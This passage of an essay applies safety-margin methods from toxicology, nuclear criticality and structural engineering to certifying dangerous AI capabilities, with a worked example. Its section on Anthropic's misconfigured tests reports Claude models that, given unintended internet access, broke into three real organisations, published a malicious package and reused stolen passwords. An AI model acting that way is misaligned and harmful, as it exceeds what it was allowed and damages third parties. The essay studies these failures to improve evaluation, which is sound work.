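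Anthropic replaced the buffer in October 2024. The new version of the policy, which has since been rewritten again, required evaluators to consider the tools, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next full round of tests. A forecast can take account of what evaluators know about a particular model, which a fixed factor of six could not. But an outsider could check whether a model had stayed within the buffer, while an informal forecast is hard to check unless the company publishes it and later compares it with what happened.

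### Making weak elicitation count against the developer

A fixed safety factor for elicitation would reward less thorough testing, as the NOAEL does. Suppose two developers have identical models. One spends a day on elicitation and gets a success rate of 1 per cent, while the other spends a month and gets 4 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent and each result is multiplied by a factor of 3, the first model passes at 3 per cent and the second fails at 12 per cent.

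A regulator could avoid this by requiring a larger factor for less elicitation, as toxicologists do when they divide by an extra factor of 10 after a short study. The careful developer might then use a factor of 1.2 and the other a factor of 10, giving 4.8 and 10 per cent, so only the careful one would pass. These numbers are invented. To get real ones, a regulator would have to record how much further other people improved models after a day or a month of elicitation.

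Evaluators could also copy the benchmark dose more directly. They would measure the success rate after a day, a week and a month of elicitation, fit a curve, and extend it to the effort they expect from a serious attacker. The certificate would use the upper end of the curve's uncertainty range at that point. With few attempts or little variation in effort, that range would be wide and the model would probably fail certification. However, the evaluators would be extrapolating beyond their data, whereas toxicologists usually read the benchmark dose from between doses they have tested. The curve would also leave out any elicitation technique invented after the test.

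## Checking predictions and holding back a margin: nuclear criticality safety

Evaluators who extrapolate a curve to the effort a serious attacker might make are predicting a result nobody has measured. Nuclear engineers routinely rely on such predictions and have strict rules about how far to trust them.

### Why engineers calculate instead of testing

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons come out. Some escape the material, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 neutrons become 900, then 810, and only about five remain after 50 generations. At exactly 1 the chain reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the material critical. Above 1 the number of neutrons keeps growing, and the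 burst of radiation can give people nearby a fatal dose in less than a second.

The value of k depends on the uranium's mass, enrichment and shape, and on what surrounds it. Water usually raises k because it reflects escaping neutrons back and slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to cause fission.

An operator has to show that a tank would be safe even in credible accidents, such as a flood or overfilling. The operator could in theory test the tank by adding uranium until it was nearly critical, but testing the accidents would create the danger that the test was meant to rule out. Specialists have carried out thousands of controlled critical experiments in laboratories, in which they brought k to about 1 and recorded exactly what was needed to reach it. Few new experiments imitate real industrial operations, so operators calculate k with a computer program and check the program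 against existing experiments.

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) writes the US standards for this work. According to ANS (2014), ANSI/ANS-8.1 covers fissionable material outside reactors and sets requirements for validating any calculation method. Validation means comparing the method's results with measurements. A companion standard, ANSI/ANS-8.24, covers validation in detail.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also published guides. Its 2001 *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* is for plants that process nuclear fuel. Its 2025 *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* is for all types of operation and includes newer techniques.

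### Finding the bias

Engineers first list the features of the operation that affect neutrons, including the type of uranium, the materials around it and how fast the neutrons travel. They then choose experiments with similar features. In 2001 the NRC wanted a technical justification for using fewer than ten experiments. Engineers now often use dozens or even hundreds.

The experiments should come from several independent series. If one laboratory used the same batch of uranium in 30 experiments and described it wrongly, all 30 results share the error, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent results. The same is true of AI test prompts written from one template. Engineers may leave out an experiment for a physical reason, but not just because leaving it out would make the limit less restrictive.

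The program then calculates k for each experiment. The true value is about 1, so if the calculated values average 0.995, the program has a bias of −0.005. A negative bias is dangerous because it makes uranium look safer than it is.

The error in the next calculation could be larger than the average error, so engineers also work out the uncertainty in the bias. They usually want 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of similar systems would give a calculated k above a certain value. To find that value, they multiply the standard deviation by a factor from statistical tables, which is 2.911 for ten experiments and 2.065 for 50.

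In the NRC's sample calculation, the average calculated k for 25 experiments was 0.99983, so there was almost no bias. But the standard deviation was 0.01056, and multiplying it by 2.292 gave an uncertainty of 0.024. This was more than 100 times the bias, so an engineer who corrected only for the bias would have ignored nearly all of the possible error.

That method assumes the results follow a bell curve. If they don't, engineers can start from the lowest result instead. With 59 experiments, they can be 95 per cent confident that 95 per cent of similar systems would give a value above the lowest result. The same calculation gave the 59 failures in a row needed to clear an AI model at a 5 per cent limit. With fewer experiments, engineers subtract an extra margin, such as 0.02 for 25 experiments.

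### From the bias to a limit

Engineers subtract the bias, its uncertainty and an administrative margin from 1. The result is the upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k that they will accept. For example:

| Step | Value of k |
|---|---|
| Critical | 1.000 |
| Allowance for the bias | −0.005 |
| Allowance for its uncertainty | −0.010 |
| Administrative margin | −0.050 |
| Upper subcritical limit | 0.935 |

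Most of these programs follow simulated neutrons along random paths, so each answer has a small statistical error. Engineers add two standard deviations of that error before comparing the answer with the limit. If two standard deviations are 0.002, a tank for which the program gives 0.925 passes with a total of 0.927, while a tank at 0.934 fails with a total of 0.936.

The second tank is very probably subcritical, but the burden of proof is on the operator, who has to redesign the tank or find better evidence. If more experiments on similar systems reduced the uncertainty from 0.010 to 0.006, the limit would rise to 0.939 and the tank would pass. As with the benchmark dose in toxicology, better evidence can raise the limit.

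The NRC's 2001 guide does not allow a higher limit when a program overestimates k. If the calculated values averaged 1.005 instead of 0.995, adjusting for that bias would raise the limit to 0.945, but the guide sets a positive bias to zero, which gives 0.940. ANSI/ANS-8.24 allows credit for a positive bias if the experiments closely match the operation. The NRC has generally not accepted such credit in licence applications, although its staff may consider it case by case if the causes of the bias are known.

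The NRC's 2025 guide expresses some doubts about this distinction. It says that an engineer can also underestimate a negative bias, which is just as unsafe, and that the best protection in both cases is a thorough comparison with similar experiments. The guide is right that the sign of the bias doesn't make an estimate reliable. But a program can overestimate k in the experiments because of an error that is absent or smaller in the operator's plant, and ignoring a positive bias lowers the operator's limit only slightly.

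The administrative margin covers problems nobody has anticipated. Engineers often use 0.05, and the NRC's 2001 guide sets a minimum of 0.02. They subtract a separate amount for gaps they know about, such as a material that appears in none of the experiments. The size of the administrative margin depends partly on how well the operator controls the process. The NRC gives the example of a container whose dimensions may vary by half an inch. If that variation changes k by 0.01 and would be clearly evident, a margin of 0.02 is justified. A process that relies on people following rules may need a larger margin.

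### Staying inside the range of validity

A program can be accurate for one kind of system and inaccurate for another, because calculations for fast and slow neutrons depend on different parts of the nuclear data. The NRC's 2025 guide illustrates the effect of defining the range of validity too broadly with an example that combines experiments on two forms of highly enriched uranium, solid metal and solutions in water. The bias was −0.0038 for the solutions, +0.0012 for the metal and −0.0013 for all the experiments together, so an engineer who used the combined figure for a tank of solution would allow for only about a third of the bias.

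They then tried a solution made with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Its neutron energies fell between those of the metal and the ordinary solutions, so it seemed well inside the range of the other experiments. A line fitted to those experiments predicted a bias of −0.002, but the true bias was −0.0125. The difference of about 0.01 would use up a fifth of an administrative margin of 0.05, or half of a margin of 0.02.

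A new system can therefore be inside the range on one measure and still be unlike anything engineers have tested. Adding a few heavy-water experiments to a large collection would not solve this, because the other results would dominate the average.

Engineers can now measure similarity more directly by calculating how much each piece of nuclear data affects k in both the experiment and the planned operation. They combine this with estimates of the errors in the data to get a correlation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has treated an experiment as similar if the correlation is above 0.9 and marginally similar if it is between 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation still depends on the error estimates. A few experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel once had correlations above 0.8 with a system containing spent reactor fuel. After an update to the error estimates, none did, and after a later update,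 some did again.

Going beyond the tested range is riskier still. The NRC's 2001 guide generally calls for new experiments if the operation is more than 10 per cent outside that range. The validation also covers only one version of the program and its data, on one computer system, so engineers have to reassess it after any update, including a patch.

Plenty of data does not help much if nobody recorded the conditions well. Every working nuclear power station is a critical system, so its records provide data for checking programs that calculate k for spent fuel. But operators do not measure local temperatures, power and water density throughout the reactor, so anyone who models it has to estimate them. NRC staff have recommended against using the records for this purpose. Public scores for AI models have a similar weakness if the developer doesn't disclose the prompts, tools and computing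 time.

### Needing two things to go wrong

Besides the limit on k, criticality safety relies on the double contingency principle in ANSI/ANS-8.1, which says that at least two unlikely, independent changes must happen at the same time before an accident is possible. For example, a tank might go critical only if somebody filled it with solution that was too concentrated and the room also flooded. The operator would calculate k for each change alone and show that it stayed below the limit.

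The changes have to be independent. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, the chance of both in the same year is one in a million. If one raises the chance of the other to 10 per cent, the chance of both rises to one in 10,000. A worker who both mixes the solution and checks its concentration might make the same mistake twice, so the check would add little protection.

An exception applies to plants where shielding or confinement protects workers from the effects of an accident. ANS (2026), replying to an inquiry about another standard, explained that the number of unlikely changes may be reduced to one at such plants.

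The shape of a vessel can make an accident impossible without anyone having to follow a rule. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a vessel with a large surface for its volume has a lower k. A sphere that holds 40 litres has a surface of about 0.57 square metres, and a pipe 15 centimetres across that holds the same amount has nearly twice as much. If a pipe is narrow enough, a given solution cannot go critical in it however long the pipe is, provided nothing nearby reflects too many neutrons back into it.

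Bowen (2026), in a presentation for the American Nuclear Society, lists thin slabs and narrow pipes among the shapes that make criticality impossible. Operators can also limit the amount of uranium, keep water away, space containers apart and rely on procedures and training. In a draft standard on nuclear facility design in general, the US Department of Energy (DOE) prefers equipment to rules that people have to follow, and passive equipment to equipment that has to operate. A narrow pipe fits both preferences because it prevents criticality without power, maintenance or training.

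### The accident at Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent. The plant had a tall, narrow vessel that was safe because of its shape, but to save time the workers mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured it into a wide precipitation tank. The limit for that tank was 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and they put in about 16 kilograms. As they poured in the seventh bucketful, the solution went critical.

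The reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours. A jacket of cooling water around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution, and the reaction stopped only after other workers drained the jacket. Two of the three men died from the radiation.

Even a perfectly accurate calculation for 2.4 kilograms in that tank would not have prevented the accident, and neither would doubling the administrative margin, because the tank held nearly seven times the permitted amount. According to the NRC's 2001 guide, the margin on k is meant to allow for errors in predicting k for the arrangement that engineers have described, not for upsets in the process.

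The tank's safety depended on workers obeying a mass limit. One decision to save time explained all the extra batches, though an analyst might have counted each as a separate unlikely error. The company had been using buckets for years without the regulator's approval, and neither the company nor the regulator had considered a criticality accident credible. The same shortcut would have been harmless if the only available tank had been narrow.

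An AI certificate can fail the same way if a customer connects the model to much more powerful tools than the certificate lists. When tests can't rule out a capability, one fallback is to limit what goes into the system, such as its tools or training data.

### Predicting an AI model from earlier ones

Predicting an AI model's capability from the capabilities of earlier models is the equivalent of calculating k. A developer may want a prediction before training a model, and a regulator may need one to decide when to test again. Either could validate the prediction method as nuclear engineers validate theirs, by predicting the results of tests that evaluators have already run, using only information available before each test, and comparing the predictions with the actual results.

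Suppose a method predicts the longest task that a model can complete reliably. For five past models, the measured length was 1.1, 1.5, 0.9, 2.0 and 1.3 times the prediction. The method is biased in the unsafe direction, because models typically completed tasks about 1.3 times as long as predicted. With only five results, the statistical multiplier applied to the scatter is 4.2. To allow for both the bias and its uncertainty, the next prediction must be multiplied by 4.7. A model predicted to manage one-hour tasks would therefore have to be treated as able to manage tasks of nearly five hours, even before any administrative margin is subtracted from the limit. With 25 results and the same bias and scatter, the factor would fall to 2.6.

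This calculation treats the next model as another member of the same group and assumes that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve. Five results are too few to check either assumption. If the predictions were too high on average, the certifier should not lower the next prediction to correct for it.

### How one forecast would have done

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published enough about cyber capability to try this on real figures. Like METR, it estimates the length of task that a model can complete, but it uses hacking tasks and a success rate of 80 per cent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task that models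 could complete was also doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 over a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Someone who planned with the earlier eight-month figure would have expected less than half as much progress.

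The effect on a certificate could be large. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would complete 16-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. A regulator who had set the limit at one hour and extrapolated from that model would have expected AI to cross it in about 15 months on the eight-month trend, or about nine on the 4.7-month trend. Both trends would have allowed too much time, because by May 2026, around eight months after the release, AISI was reporting that Mythos Preview had completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

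AISI called its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so this is a test of how someone else might have used it. The test is also small, because the shorter doubling time and the two later models belong to one series of results and are not several independent failures. AISI also calculated a trend from METR's results on software tasks, where including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

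Still, the errors for cyber tasks were in the unsafe direction, and the statistics available beforehand gave little indication of their size. When AISI left out one model at a time from the data before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore did not depend on any one model, but this check could not show whether the next models would follow it, just as a line through the metal and water experiments could not show how a heavy-water solution would behave.

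The range of validity may explain part of the revision. The 4.7-month figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Including older models in the trend could have hidden the faster progress, much as the experiments with metal hid the bias for solutions.

AISI's measurements have limits too. It allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task and used simple supporting software, which made models comparable but understated what they could do. In tests on larger practice networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve with more. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these networks in three of ten attempts, although no model had done so before. A nuclear engineer would have required a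 new validation for the newer version.

AISI could not say precisely how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, because both models completed nearly all the longest tasks. Nuclear engineers know the true k of their benchmark experiments to within a fraction of a per cent, so they can measure how wrong a prediction was. An AI evaluator whose tests are too easy knows only that the prediction was too low, not by how much, and so cannot calculate a margin.

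The nuclear margins work because the errors are small compared with the distance to the limit. Even the heavy-water error was only about 0.01, against a margin of 0.05. The cyber trend could be wrong by a factor of two within a year, and there are too few past models to show how much worse the error might get. So a certifier should not use the trend to clear an untested model. A prediction is more useful for deciding when to test. If the cautious end of the predicted range reaches the limit in six months, evaluators need harder tasks ready before then.

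## Setting margins from known variation: structural engineering

The margin needed depends on the errors it has to cover. Structural engineers have measured many of these errors, because they can crush hundreds of concrete samples and look up decades of wind records. They use those measurements to decide how much stronger a beam should be than its load requires.

### What a factor of 1.67 is worth

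Engineers used to rely on a single safety factor. Ellingwood's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* gives the example of keeping the stress in a structure below 60 per cent of the stress at which the material yields, or deforms permanently, which is a safety factor of about 1.67. Building code writers chose such factors by judgement, as Lehman and Fitzhugh did with toxicology's factor of 100, and nobody knew how likely a structure designed this way was to fail.

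To calculate the risk, an engineer needs to know how much the strength and the load vary. Suppose beams of a certain type can carry 300 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The heaviest load a beam will meet in 50 years averages 180, with a standard deviation of 27. The beam fails if the load exceeds the strength, so the engineer subtracts the load from the strength to get the spare strength. This averages 120, with a standard deviation of √(30² + 27²) = 40.4.

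The reliability index is the average spare strength divided by its standard deviation, here 120 ÷ 40.4 = 3.0. If strength and load are independent and both follow a bell curve, the chance that the spare strength falls below zero is about 0.15 per cent.

| | Original scatter | Twice the scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength ÷ average load | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Standard deviations of strength and load | 30 and 27 | 60 and 54 |
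| Reliability index | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of failure in 50 years | 0.15% | 6.9% |
| Safety factor needed for an index of 3.8 | 1.85 | 2.70 |

Both beams have the same safety factor, but one is more than 40 times as likely to fail. Likewise, nobody can tell whether the elicitation factor of 3 in the earlier example is cautious without knowing how much the gains from better elicitation vary.

The last row of the table uses the target in BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of a European standard. For homes and offices, the standard sets a target index of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 14,000. Neither beam meets this target. The target is 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter and 4.3 for buildings such as concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people.

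The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, also takes the cost of safety into account. Its *Target Reliability* recommends a lower reliability target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, as with earthquakes, because a high one would be too expensive to meet. An AI regulator should hesitate to copy this, since it would relax the limit for the systems that evaluators understand least. If the total cost including a failure would be more than ten times the cost of construction, JCSS considers the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

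### Separate factors for loads and strengths

Using a single safety factor for all loads ignores the fact that some are much easier to predict than others. Suppose two roof beams both have an average strength of 300, with a standard deviation of 30, and an average load of 180. One carries mainly the roof's own weight, so its load has a standard deviation of 9. The other carries mainly snow, and its load has a standard deviation of 54. The first beam has about a 0.006 per cent chance of failure, and the second about 2.6 per cent.

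Modern codes therefore use separate partial factors for different loads and materials. The engineer starts from characteristic values, which are already cautious. The characteristic strength is usually the strength that 95 per cent of pieces exceed. For the original beam this is 300 − 1.64 × 30 = 251. If the characteristic load is the load with only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, it is 180 + 1.64 × 27 = 224.

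The engineer then divides the strength by one factor and multiplies the load by another. BSI's method for deriving these factors from a target of 3.8 puts the final strength 3.04 standard deviations below its average, at 209, and the final load 2.66 standard deviations above its own average, at 252. The partial factors are 251 ÷ 209 = 1.20 for strength and 252 ÷ 224 = 1.12 for load. The beam fails the check because its final strength of 209 is less than the final load of 252.

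The factors are hard to choose well. In *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, Meinen and Steenbergen recommend a lower factor for the weight of materials that vary little and a slightly higher one for wind and snow.

### What few tests cost

Engineers introducing a new product may have only a few test results. BSI gives two sets of multipliers, one for when engineers already know the scatter from earlier work and one for when they must estimate it from the new tests. The table applies both sets to tests with an average strength of 300 and a standard deviation of 30.

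| Number of tests | Usable strength, scatter already known | Usable strength, scatter estimated from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | No value |
| 4 | 197 | Below zero |
| 5 | 199 | 65 |
| 10 | 203 | 165 |
| 30 | 206 | 197 |
| Unlimited | 209 | 209 |

With four tests and no earlier knowledge, the engineer can't claim any strength. One test of a familiar type of product lets the engineer claim a higher strength than ten tests of an unfamiliar one. A long record of similar products can therefore be more useful than many new tests, and an AI developer can't get such a record by running more tests on its latest model.

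BSI's multipliers are less strict than those used in nuclear criticality safety. To estimate a value that 95 per cent of cases exceed from ten results, a structural engineer subtracts 1.92 standard deviations from the mean, while a nuclear engineer subtracts 2.911. BSI's method corresponds to about 75 per cent confidence in the estimate, compared with 95 per cent for the nuclear method.

BSI also requires engineers to agree a test plan in advance, including a prediction of the results and of how the piece will fail. If the results differ significantly from the prediction, engineers should look for an explanation, which may mean more tests or a different theory. AI evaluators could likewise write down beforehand which step of an attack they expect to stop the model. A model that fails at a different step may have found a route the evaluators had not considered.

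### Proof loading

Engineers can also test the actual structure. In a proof load test, they put more weight on a bridge than it should ever have to carry, for example by parking heavy lorries on it. If the bridge holds, they know it is not one of the weakest.

The beams with twice the scatter had a 6.9 per cent chance of failure. Suppose engineers proof-load them to 240, which breaks about 16 per cent of them. The survivors are all stronger than 240, so their chance of failure in use falls to about 2.3 per cent. A load of 270 would reduce it to 1.0 per cent but break 31 per cent of the beams, including many that would have lasted 50 years.

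That calculation assumes that the test does not damage the structures that pass. But a heavy load can start an unnoticed crack that weakens a beam. The test also covers only the kind of load applied. A bridge that holds a row of stationary lorries could still fail in an earthquake, or after 20 years of rust.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is to give the model more help in the test than attackers are likely to have. OpenAI ran a test of this type when it tried to make copies of gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. A model that still fails at the dangerous tasks has some margin against that kind of help, but not against techniques nobody has tried. The test is also risky, because if the training works, the evaluators have a dangerous model to keep secure.

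### Calibrating to structures that have stood

The target of 3.8 is based partly on past practice. Vrouwenvelder (2023) reports in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* that codes had no formal targets before 1970 and that later targets were based partly on calibration to earlier codes. Ellingwood led similar work in the United States, where he and three colleagues gathered statistics on loads and strengths, compared them with existing practice, and calculated the partial factors needed to reach the reliability they wanted. BSI states that most of the Eurocode factors were based mainly on experience of building.

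Calibration also cancels some errors in the calculations, as long as new buildings are similar to old ones. Suppose engineers overestimate every wind load by 10 per cent. The index they calculate for old buildings will be too low, but if they design new buildings to that index using the same mistaken loads, the new buildings will be about as safe as the old. The calculated probabilities may still be wrong, and BSI calls them "notional" values that do not necessarily represent actual failure rates.

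Even a mature code does not make every structure equally safe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculated reliability indices from 2.9 to 6.8 for typical members designed under different countries' rules. The lowest corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 500, and the highest to one in nearly 200 billion. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also reports a large scatter in the index. The average was generally above the target, but a non-negligible share of designs fell below it. Europe is now preparing a second generation of the codes, and Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, report that the targets and factors are still under discussion.

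Taras (2021) counts about 70 years of experience with essentially the same notional level of safety for standard grades of steel. The long record behind these codes matters because their targets are so strict. BSI's target reliability index of 4.7 for ordinary buildings allows a failure probability of about one in 770,000 per year. Confirming this from experience alone, using the same arithmetic as for an AI model that fails every attempt, would take about 2.3 million building-years without a collapse, or 46,000 buildings standing for 50 years.

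Experience is a less reliable guide when designs change quickly. Ellingwood argues that setting safety factors by judgement works well when a technology is stable or develops slowly, because engineers can then learn from failures before they revise the code. He also notes that safety factors have generally fallen over the past century. Lower factors save material, but each reduction moves new designs a little further from the structures that justified the previous reduction.

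### Errors that no factor covers

Most structural failures have little to do with ordinary variation in loads and materials. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of failures to human error. For example, a designer might misread a drawing, or a builder might leave out some of the steel. Engineers call a serious mistake of this kind a gross error.

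The range is wide partly because "human error" is loosely defined. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators in construction often stop once they have found someone's mistake, without asking whether a tight budget or poor planning made it likely. But even at the lower figure, the reliability index would leave out the cause of more than half of failures. If error causes 80 per cent of failures, a new code that halved the failures from ordinary variation would prevent only 10 per cent of the total.

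Both BSI and JCSS state that their targets exclude human error. A larger safety factor can happen to save a beam built with too little steel, but it does not make mistakes less common. To reduce mistakes, BSI relies on checking. The designer may check their own plans for a farm building, but a different person should check the plans for an office, and a separate organisation should check those for a concert hall. According to JRC, the Eurocodes also require robustness, meaning that a mistake or an explosion should not cause disproportionate damage. For example, the failure of one column should not bring down the whole building.

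Hansson's *Safety Factors* lists five things that safety factors guard against. Two of them, unexpectedly high loads and unexpectedly weak materials, are forms of variation, which engineers can measure. The other three, which Hansson classes as genuine uncertainty, are an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can increase a safety factor to allow for these three, but they cannot use tests of steel to calculate by how much.

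The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed in a way its designers had not considered. It opened in July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres and a deck only 12 metres wide, with shallow, solid girders. The designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of winds much stronger than any the bridge met. On 7 November, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour, the deck began to twist from side to side. The twisting changed how the air flowed around the deck, and the air then pushed it further with each swing. After about an hour of twisting, the main span fell into the water.

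Investigators found that the bridge was strong enough for the steady forces that engineers usually considered. Stronger steel would not have solved the problem, because the calculation left out the interaction between the wind and the moving deck. The replacement opened in 1950, after engineers had tested models of it in a wind tunnel. It had a wider deck and deep, open trusses that made it much stiffer.

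Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and the deck at Tacoma had moved up and down noticeably since its construction. Both were warnings, but the bridges built in between had stood, and designers had gradually made their decks more slender. The span at Tacoma was 72 times the width of the deck, compared with 47 times at the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. The success of the earlier bridges was therefore poor evidence that one so much narrower and lighter would be safe.

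### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

AI evaluators have made gross errors too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models were asked to break into fictional companies on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

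In one case a model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords it collected there to get further into that company's systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its records.

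More test runs would have given a more precise success rate but would not have revealed the mistake. Anthropic lists measures that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran. These measures resemble the independent checks that structural engineers use to guard against gross error.

The incidents also show how a faulty test could lead to a false clearance. In at least two of the three, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and then looked elsewhere. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model found the hidden text might have counted those runs as failures, even though the model had broken into a real company. Running a known positive in the same environment could have exposed the problem, because it would have had trouble reaching the target too.

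Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This is not a reliable failure rate for AI tests in general. All six runs involved environments from one partner and a shared misunderstanding, so they are not independent, and another laboratory's rate could be much higher or lower. The figures come from Anthropic's own account, and the company warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also said that two disclosures in nine days, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, do not establish a pattern across the industry.

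### The record that AI does not have

To set a safety factor for AI as structural engineers do, a certifier would need to know how far evaluations usually underestimate what models can do. BSI allows statistical methods only when there are enough data from a sufficiently uniform group. The few elicitation results described earlier meet neither condition, so a reliability index calculated from them would be precise but poorly supported.

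AI also lacks a long record of comparable systems. Public lists of incidents are a start, such as the OECD monitor that includes *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But calculating a failure rate also requires the number of systems that did not fail and the conditions in which people used them. Anthropic's total of 141,006 runs is useful for this reason, and other developers could publish similar figures.

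To set elicitation factors, a regulator would need a record of later improvements, which it could also use to estimate how often certificates proved wrong. If 59 comparable certificates all proved correct, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the method was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Twelve companies each certifying two models a year would take about two and a half years to produce 59 certificates. By then the earliest models might be too different from the latest ones to count as comparable. Confirming an error rate as low as the Eurocode's one in 14,000 would take about 41,000 certificates.

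## A worked certificate for an AI capability

A certifier who has to decide now cannot wait for that record to build up, but can still take the steps in order and find out which ones the decision depends on. The rule, the model and all the test results in the example below are invented.

### The rule and the test

A regulator forbids the release of any AI system that can complete 10 per cent or more of a defined class of expert tasks without help. Each task, which takes a professional one to two working days, is to break into a practice copy of a small company's network. "Without help" means that nobody gives the system information or advice after the task begins. The regulator keeps a secret pool of 5,000 such tasks.

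A developer wants to release a model, M. The null hypothesis is that M's success rate is 10 per cent or more, so the developer has to produce evidence against it. Evaluators draw 200 tasks at random from the pool and give M one attempt at each, with tools and a time limit that they specified in advance. M completes two of the tasks.

The upper bound works the same way as for a run of failures. It is the success rate at which a model would have a 5 per cent chance of two or fewer successes, here 3.1 per cent. A model at the 10 per cent limit would score this low about one time in five million, so luck is very unlikely to explain M's result.

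### Successes that the test missed

The evaluators' grading program sometimes misses a successful break-in. To find out how often, they run a known positive, a model they have trained to break into such networks, and ask experts to read the records. The experts find 400 successes, of which the program recorded 320, or 80 per cent. If the program misses M's successes at the same rate, the evaluators have to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 3.9 per cent.

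*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a more general formula for graders that make both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader records as successes, here 0.8. Specificity is the share of real failures that the grader records as failures. If the grader never passes a failed attempt, specificity is 1 and the formula simply divides the uncorrected bound by 0.8, which gives 3.9 per cent. If it passes 0.5 per cent of failed attempts, the corrected bound is 3.3 per cent. A certifier should be as reluctant to lower the bound for this reason as the NRC is to raise a limit because a program overestimates k.

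Evaluators should apply the correction to the upper bound as well as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automatic grader that checked an AI agent's transactions, describes a batch in which the grader flagged no defects although people confirmed 23. The correction formula could not account for any of them. If the program had recorded no successes for M, the corrected score would still be zero, but the corrected bound would be 1.9 per cent.

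The 80 per cent sensitivity is an estimate. For 95 per cent confidence in the two figures together, the evaluators could calculate each at 97.5 per cent confidence. The bound from the test is then 3.6 per cent and the sensitivity may be as low as 76 per cent, which together give a bound of 4.7 per cent. If the program had recorded 16 of only 20 known successes, the sensitivity could be as low as 56 per cent and the combined bound would be 6.3 per cent. The steps below treat 80 per cent as exact to keep the arithmetic simple.

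Checking more of the known positive's successes would not show that the program scores M's successes in the same way. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about a grader that researchers had checked on 288 items and wanted to use on 300 others. M might break in by an unusual route that the program misses more often. Experts could read the records of all 198 attempts that the program marked as failures. This would take a lot of their time if the tasks were long, but they could count the missed successes instead of assuming that the program treats both models' successes alike.

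### The factor that decides the result

The certifier next multiplies the bound by a safety factor, to allow for existing elicitation techniques that the evaluators did not use.

| Step | With a factor of 2 | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes | 2 in 200 | 2 in 200 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Divided by 0.8 for missed successes | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Multiplied by the factor for elicitation | 7.8% | 11.7% |
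| Below the 10% limit? | Yes | No |

M passes with any factor up to about 2.6. Of the gains measured in the experiments described earlier, 1.4-fold would leave M below the limit, while 2.8-fold and 9.5-fold would take it above. The decision therefore depends on the factor, which has less evidence behind it than the other numbers, since those experiments used other models and other tasks.

A larger test would help only up to a point. The next table assumes that the program keeps recording successes in 1 per cent of attempts.

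| Number of tasks | Largest factor with which M passes |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 8.0 |

If M were tested on another 100 tasks and had one more success, it would pass with a factor of 3. But the extra tests would not show whether 3 is the right factor, and if better elicitation could raise M's success rate 9.5-fold, M could not pass however many tasks were added. The developer would learn more by paying an independent team to spend a month improving M's performance.

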